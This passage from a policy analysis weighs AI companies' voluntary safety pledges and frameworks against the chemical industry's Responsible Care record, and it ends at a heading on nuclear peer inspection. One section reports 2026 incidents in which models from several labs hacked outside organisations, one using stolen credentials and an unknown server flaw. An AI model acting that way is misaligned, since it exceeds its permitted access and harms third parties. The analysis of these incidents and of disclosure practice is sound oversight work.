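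The calculation treats q as known, but a company that is too confident in its product will underestimate how much a safety measure reduces the risk. In the original example, a company that thought the measure would cut the risk by only one point would see a gain of $20 million for itself, and the penalty would have to exceed $720 million to change its mind. The calculation also leaves out retaliation between companies that deal with each other for years, which might lead some of them to comply without any fine.

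The most serious omission is harm to people outside the industry. Suppose the accident would cost the public $90 billion on top of the industry's $10 billion. Each company's measure would then be worth $5 billion to society but only $500 million to the industry. If the measure cost $600 million, a body acting in its members' interests would reject it, even though the benefits to society were more than eight times the cost. Better inspection or larger fines would not help, because the standard itself would not require the measure.

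Liability law can make companies pay for some of the public's losses, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Askell and colleagues note that some harms may be too large for a company or its insurer to cover, and that others may fall on future generations, who cannot sue. An industry body can therefore help guard against accidents that would mainly hurt the industry but still require far too little protection against a catastrophe.

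### Capture and symbolic codes

An overseer is captured when it serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. A body that depends on its members for money and expertise is clearly at risk of this, though its rules may still be strict. Innes and Sam (2008) list several possible motives for voluntary cuts in pollution, including the hope of stricter standards that raise rivals' costs. A leading AI company could likewise favour a test that it could afford but a smaller competitor could not.

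Hassabis's plan partly answers this by exempting start-ups and academic systems and giving independent experts a majority on the board. Defenders of industry bodies can also reply that companies capture public agencies too. They do, but a company cannot threaten to leave a public agency's jurisdiction and take its fees with it, as a member of an industry body can. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that he preferred a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral.

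A symbolic code improves an industry's image without changing what its members do, and the chemical industry's record gives some grounds for worrying about this. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that companies began Responsible Care in response to bad public perceptions and hoped it would improve their reputation. Earlier studies found that members did not cut pollution faster than other firms. Barnett and King nonetheless found that accidents at member firms stopped hurting the rest of the industry, and they suggest that better communication with the public was the reason.

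An industry can reduce its expected losses by making accidents rarer or by using public relations to limit the damage each accident does to its reputation. Public relations can therefore weaken the motive to prevent accidents. If a good campaign cut the industry's loss from an accident from $10 billion to $2 billion, the $200 million safety measure in the calculation above would save the whole industry only $100 million. It would then be in the companies' own interest to drop it.

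Communication can still be valuable. Responsible Care's outreach included plant tours and emergency planning with local officials, and people who learn that a plant is well run have good reason to worry less. Barnett and King did not measure what members told the public, so we can't tell from their data whether members offered justified reassurance or spin. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* dismisses the charge that self-governance is "just a publicity stunt" as more of a slogan than an analysis. The article is right that a selfish motive doesn't make a safety rule useless, but someone has to check that the rule reduces risk, and the industry's own gains are poor evidence of that.

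### Using self-regulation to forestall law

Companies may also regulate themselves so that governments will not. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as deterrence. Consumers who want a law must spend time and money to get it. If firms voluntarily restrain themselves enough, the remaining benefit of a law is not worth that expense, and consumers do not campaign for one. The paper's evidence fits the model. Firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, increased.

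Pre-empting a law with a voluntary code can benefit the public as well as the companies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public but campaigning for it would cost 40, leaving a net gain of 60. If the companies offer a voluntary code worth 65, the public does slightly better by accepting it than by campaigning, and the companies avoid a stricter law.

The same example shows when it becomes one. If the campaign would cost 90, a code worth only 11 is enough to prevent it. The people AI might harm are numerous and scattered, and few of them can assess a technical standard, so organising them is probably expensive. The bargain also depends on the companies keeping their word. If they relax the code after public attention has moved on, the public must pay for another campaign. Officials may also relax their oversight, since Innes and Sam list fewer inspections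 as a possible reward for voluntary action.

In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon, one of the economists behind the deterrence model, called the sudden turn to voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious". Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, also considered agreements in which a government gives firms modest help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. He argued that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already ruled out a tax. If so, the agreements do little, but they don't displace a stronger measure, because none was available.

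The history of the AI proposals fits either account. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and only later planned a body of their own. This counts somewhat against the view that they set out to avoid a law, although a company risks little by asking for a law it does not expect to pass. Hassabis's plan also allows for voluntary tests to become compulsory. The evidence would be stronger if the companies still supported making the tests compulsory once their own body was working.

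## How well AI companies have kept their own safety promises

AI companies have made safety promises in their own frameworks, to the White House in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The leading companies have mostly kept their promises to test models and publish information. Four of them have weakened or dropped their promise to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe, the promise that could have restricted them most.

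### How a safety framework works

A safety framework consists of if-then rules. The company tests its new models for each capability it has named as dangerous, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon. If a model crosses the threshold for a capability, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it, or before training a more powerful one. Someone at the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

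Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version. The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, which dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons, required better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). To meet level 3, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It activated the level in May 2025.

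Anthropic has discretion at every step. It can redefine a threshold, as it did for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, in the seventh revision listed in its change log (Anthropic, 2026). It also interprets the tests. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the decision relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

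The company can also change the safeguards. In the month it activated level 3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Some of this discretion is unavoidable. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution where it was unsure.

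Anthropic has also reported its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, because an outsider would probably never have discovered a three-day delay. But Anthropic itself judged the risk minimal, and it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

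### The White House commitments of 2023

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous capabilities
- share information about risks
- protect model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on their models
- study risks to society
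- support work on problems such as climate change

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

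OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten companies averaged about 40%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The average for all 16 was 53%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but by their own results it could not exceed 21%, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect threats from insiders. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34.4%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

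Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises them. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated content, but half the companies had nothing to label because they made no audio or image models.

These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company might have good security that it prefers not to describe. However, at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

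Some scores may be too generous. Many of the promises were vague, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did things that worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company that already tested its models could sign, carry on as before and earn the same points.

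### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks. They also promised to halt models that posed extreme risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise but said regulation would have to accompany it. The British government later added more signatories, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

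By August 2025 there were 20 signatories, and 12 companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The 12 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Cohere, Naver, Magic and G42. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

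Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, two years after they signed the commitments. The most dependable signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already begun to adopt frameworks before the summit, so they needed the pledge least. Other companies may still have adopted frameworks because of the commitments.

### The AI Safety Index

The latest broad assessment of company practice is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The table gives the overall results and the grades for two areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

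| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

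The experts criticised the frameworks for vague thresholds and weak authority. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and xAI names no decision-maker.

The grades depend heavily on judgement. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every area. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that public documents reveal little about a company's safety culture, and that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

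The index also mixes safety practice with agreement with a cause. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could reject that call and still keep every promise it had made.

The grades are therefore a poor measure of whether companies keep their word. The index is more useful for its comparison of old and new frameworks, which anyone can check against the published texts. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's revised framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary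 system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its promise had been the clearest. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes this as a commitment to pause.

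Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the earlier commitment to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute describes the new position as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free, as any company is, to pause whenever it thought fit.

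Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

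According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision also reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The feasibility argument is the best of these. If no company can meet a standard, a company that promises to meet it before going further is promising to stop indefinitely while less careful rivals continue. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023. It says it expected some later safeguards to be impossible to achieve alone and hoped governments would have stepped in by the time they were needed. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is also an argument for caution.

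Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what it had led people to expect. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. A commenter there replied that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the commitment was binding. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it did not break the rules as written. But people who had counted on a pause, including some who may have chosen to work there because of it, had good reason to feel misled.

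In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. These are real additions, and the reports may tell outsiders more than the old policy did. The goals are less demanding. In April, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of them within six weeks. One was to launch some ambitious research projects, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

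### The incidents of 2026 and their disclosure

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

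Other companies then reported similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company did not name. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,000 test runs. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked a company after a mistake in setting up a security test gave it internet access. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

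Anthropic's review of its own records is the best example of voluntary disclosure among these cases. Google's four-month delay is the worst, and the public might have waited longer if a newspaper had not asked. Neither company clearly broke a promise, because companies have promised little about when they will report such events. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no written policy required it to notify any outside body.

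California's reporting law normally gives companies 15 days to report an incident, but it mostly covers events that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The law may well not cover a model that hacks a company during a badly configured test but physically harms no one.

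Companies may tell each other more than they tell the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which members or what kinds of incident were involved. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a warning from one company could have prevented a later incident at another.

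### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. It said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a model that was nearly ready to sell is stronger evidence of restraint than publishing a framework, because competitors can win customers while the company waits.

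Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) postponed the start of pre-training for the company's next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January. He also called for laws to slow development, which went further than the voluntary accord Anthropic and other companies had signed with President Trump.

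Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company limited internal use of one model while testing continued. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more powerful ones.

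Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as Amodei says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks a year earlier. But it continued smaller research projects, and it had announced two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

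Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the hold-ups in launching models "costly delays". Anthropic had joined the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence of whether investors agreed with him because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

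Tech Trenches raises a more serious objection, that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. The company set the original date, will choose the new one and will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The article also reports that, in a share filing on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a filing carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible but the November announcement less newsworthy.

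Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it does not always do so.

### Which promises competition changed

Companies have most reliably kept promises that required little of them or helped them sell their products. They have sometimes kept more demanding promises too. Anthropic, for example, built and applied its level 3 safeguards, and found that it could do so at a reasonable cost without waiting for its rivals.

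A promise to stop is different because what a company loses by keeping it depends on what rivals do, and this is the kind of promise that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped. Anthropic chose to delay for six weeks when its policy no longer required it. That is better than no restraint, but a rival deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on Anthropic to make the same choice again.

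The companies could solve this by each promising to pause if the others did. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause on such terms, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. But no company has agreed to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute found that the companies' proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

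## Voluntary membership in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, is one of the best-studied cases of self-regulation without outside inspection. In its early years, firms with worse pollution records were more likely to join, and members did not cut pollution faster than other firms. The programme may still have prevented accidents.

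### What members had to do

The programme began in October 1989, almost five years after the Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

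The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, made the programme compulsory for its members, about 180 firms that produced most of the industry's output. A firm that objected could stay out of the association. Members accepted ten principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health and safety, distribution, and how suppliers and customers handled products.

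The codes listed more than 100 management practices but left each firm to choose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction" in waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, but no outsider had to check the report. The association could revoke a firm's membership, but when King and Lenox wrote in 2000, it had not expelled any firm for failing to follow the codes.

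Oversight tightened slowly. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only a consultant who added up the results knew how each firm was doing. In 1996 the association's board gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and it began naming lagging firms to one of its committees. Board members and staff then urged those firms to do more, and some of the firms reportedly resigned. A firm could also ask a team of industry managers and outsiders to review its systems. The team would check, for example, that the firm had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked.

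In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded. When callers repeated the exercise in 1998, only 25% of plants were willing and able to give the information.

### Who joined, and whether they polluted less

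King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American plants release. Their data covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, and calculated

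relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox averaged the scores of a firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

Members tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and to depend more on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. But they also had higher relative emissions and worked in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox suggest that such firms wanted a form of insurance. After an accident, a member could cite the codes as evidence that it had not been negligent. Membership also made these firms harder to tell apart from cleaner ones.

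This is an example of adverse selection, in which a scheme tends to attract the firms with the most to hide when membership improves their image and requires little of them.

After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

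Comparing members with non-members can mislead because firms choose whether to join. If the firms that join are those that find pollution hardest to cut, their slow progress may not be the programme's fault. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from differences in who joins by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For instance, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might bring the whole company into the programme, including a plant in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. Any change at the Louisiana plant would then be more likely to reflect the programme.

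They also questioned the earlier study's data on plant size, which relied partly on plants' own reports of changes in output. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was about 20% higher at members' plants than at similar plants outside the programme. After they corrected for firms' choice to join, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so most of it was due to which firms joined. The likely effects ranged from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase, so the programme probably did not reduce pollution by much.

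Some versions of their analysis found that membership raised pollution by 7% to 9%. For comparison, pollution across all plants fell by 6% in a typical year. These figures come from a draft. According to Li and colleagues, the final version, published in 2013, found that the programme made members' environmental performance worse.

The draft also found that the programme helped least at plants that were already clean. Dirtier plants may have benefited from pressure or advice from other members, so the programme did not simply shelter the worst performers.

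### Why accidents may have fallen

The same two economists found a more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Using a second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents.

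The larger estimate is hard to believe. Members' plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for their study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* These figures cover only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The model implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 such accidents without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. It also implies that, without the programme, the rate for accidents connected with process safety or the programme's codes would have been 6.70. Both figures cannot be right, because those accidents are only some of the total. The result was also significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard.

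The matching estimate is more plausible. It amounts to a reduction of about 30% relative to members' actual accident rate. But matching can adjust only for differences recorded in the data, so the evidence on accidents is encouraging but not strong.

A programme could reduce accidents without reducing pollution because accidents and pollution affect a firm's costs differently. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that an accident can raise a firm's insurance and liability costs, and that workers have their own reasons to avoid one. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and face other chief executives may give safety more attention, which costs relatively little. But cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and some of the pollutants were unregulated, so a firm might save nothing by reducing them.

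An AI code may likewise work best against failures that hurt the company responsible, such as a leak of customers' data.

### What certification changed

The association approved compulsory third-party certification in June 2002 and required it from 2005. Every member had to complete its first certification by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. King, writing for Tuck School of Business, said a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

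Two later studies tested the effect of third-party certification by comparing members' plants with other plants before and after the change. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions. Neither result proves that certification had no effect, and a modest reduction in serious accidents would be hard to detect because they are rare.

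Certification may also have come too late to make much difference to safety. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that membership no longer reduced accidents significantly between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme reduced accidents only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

For pollution, the more likely problem is that the standard was too weak for independent inspection to help much. The certificate covered a firm's management practices, so an auditor could confirm that a firm had a procedure for reducing waste and followed it, even if the firm had set itself an easy target.

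### How a cheap badge attracts poor performers

Lenox, drawing on his work with King and Nash, sorts firms into leaders, which join a voluntary program and improve; laggards, which join without improving; loners, which improve without joining; and free riders, which do neither. Laggards cause problems because customers and regulators can learn little about a firm from a membership that leaders and laggards share. Outsiders may also press a laggard less to improve once it has joined.

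As a hypothetical example, suppose membership is worth $60 million a year to a firm with a poor record, meeting the code would cost it $100 million, and filling in the forms would cost $1 million. The firm would lose $40 million by joining if it had to meet the code, so it would stay out. But if nobody checks compliance, it can join, send in the forms and gain $59 million.

Expulsion may not be enough to keep such a firm out. If inspectors catch it half the time, and getting caught loses it the whole value of membership for that year, it still expects to gain $29 million by joining, because expulsion only takes away what membership gave it. To deter the firm, getting caught would have to cost it more than another $58 million, perhaps in business lost after the body published the reason for the expulsion.

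In theory, clean firms should leave as membership becomes a weaker sign of good environmental performance. King and Lenox found no evidence that clean firms were leaving or that dirty ones were joining in large numbers. One likely reason is that the association also lobbied for its members, which gave them an incentive to stay regardless of what membership signaled.

A membership badge can also be useful to customers who care about the standards behind it. Nash describes an optional environmental code for American textile makers that about a third of their association's members adopted. The adopters tended to supply companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had codes of their own. Large business customers could put similar pressure on AI companies if they asked for proof of safe practice instead of accepting a membership logo.

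### Which companies have joined the AI schemes

AI companies can now choose from several overlapping schemes. The Frontier Model Forum had six members in 2025. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which carries no penalties, according to National Law Review. Ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, possibly before the end of the year, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

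| Company | Frontier Model Forum (2025) | White House accord | Paris call | Founder of the planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Not named | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Not named | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Not named | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Not named | No |
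| Mistral | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | No | No | Not named | No |

"Not named" means that a company may be among the six signatories BetaKit does not list.

There are some signs that AI companies can get credit for joining voluntary schemes while doing little on safety. Mistral signed the Paris call although, as of June, it had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. xAI signed the White House accord, and both companies received an overall F in the Future of Life Institute's index. But the companies with the best grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also joined the most schemes (Google DeepMind through its parent company). On safety practices, the AI industry does not yet show the pattern that King and Lenox found in the chemical industry.

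The AI companies resemble the chemical firms more closely in how dangerous their work is than in how much care they take. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and all four belong to the forum and signed the accord. King and Lenox found that firms in the dirtier branches of the chemical industry were more likely to join. A company in a hazardous business has good reason to want both better safety and a better image, and membership alone doesn't show which it wants more.

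### Developers outside the schemes

Responsible Care could manage without most of the firms that stayed out, which tended to be smaller or to make few chemicals. Lenox thought their absence would probably not worry the public much or cause the programme to fail. The developers missing from the AI schemes matter more. Chinese developers produced nearly a third of the notable models of 2025, yet no Chinese company belonged to the Frontier Model Forum that year, and none signed the accord or is among the standards authority's founders. Neither the Chinese nor the US government signed the Paris call.

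The companies that signed the Paris call promised to shut down their systems when something went seriously wrong. Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, can shut down a model on their own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded.

李 reports that the standards authority's first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that these developers will have little say in the standards and that the authority will become a barrier to new competitors. The public also has reason to worry, since a dangerous model could come from a developer that nobody has assessed.

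Members can sometimes use trade to pressure outsiders. Nash describes a code for chemical distributors that requires them to stop doing business with customers whose practices violate it. Cloud companies and chip makers could set similar conditions for the AI developers they supply. These conditions would not affect a developer that had its own chips or bought them elsewhere.

### Where to draw the line for membership

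A body for frontier developers has to decide which developers count as frontier. The simplest test is the amount of compute used to train a model. The Toxics Release Inventory similarly requires a plant to report only if, among other conditions, it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds.

An AI developer could stay below a compute threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or by counting stages of training separately. A fixed threshold would also become outdated. If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent rate, the largest run in three years will be about a hundred times the size of today's largest. The body could instead cover the ten largest models at any time, but the eleventh might be just as dangerous, and a company might not know in advance whether its model would be covered.

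Tests of dangerous capabilities measure something closer to what the body cares about, but their results depend on how hard the tester tries. A developer that wanted to avoid the rules could make little effort to draw out its model's abilities, or test the model without the tools that customers would later give it. A developer that wanted the prestige of membership would have an incentive to draw out as much capability as it could.

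The founders also have an interest in how high the membership threshold is. A high threshold would keep competitors from helping to write the standards, while a low one would burden smaller competitors most.

The body could reduce these problems by running the tests itself, but a developer outside the scheme has no duty to hand over an unreleased model. Open-weight models are easier to check because the body could download and test them without permission, but only after their release, when nobody could recall them.

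## Peer inspection in nuclear power and offshore drilling

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends engineers from American nuclear plants to inspect plants that other companies run. INPO has probably made those plants safer, but it works alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant and an insurer that can see INPO's ratings. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the offshore oil industry put its own safety body inside its trade association, and reviewers later found little evidence that companies were working together on safety culture.

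### How INPO works

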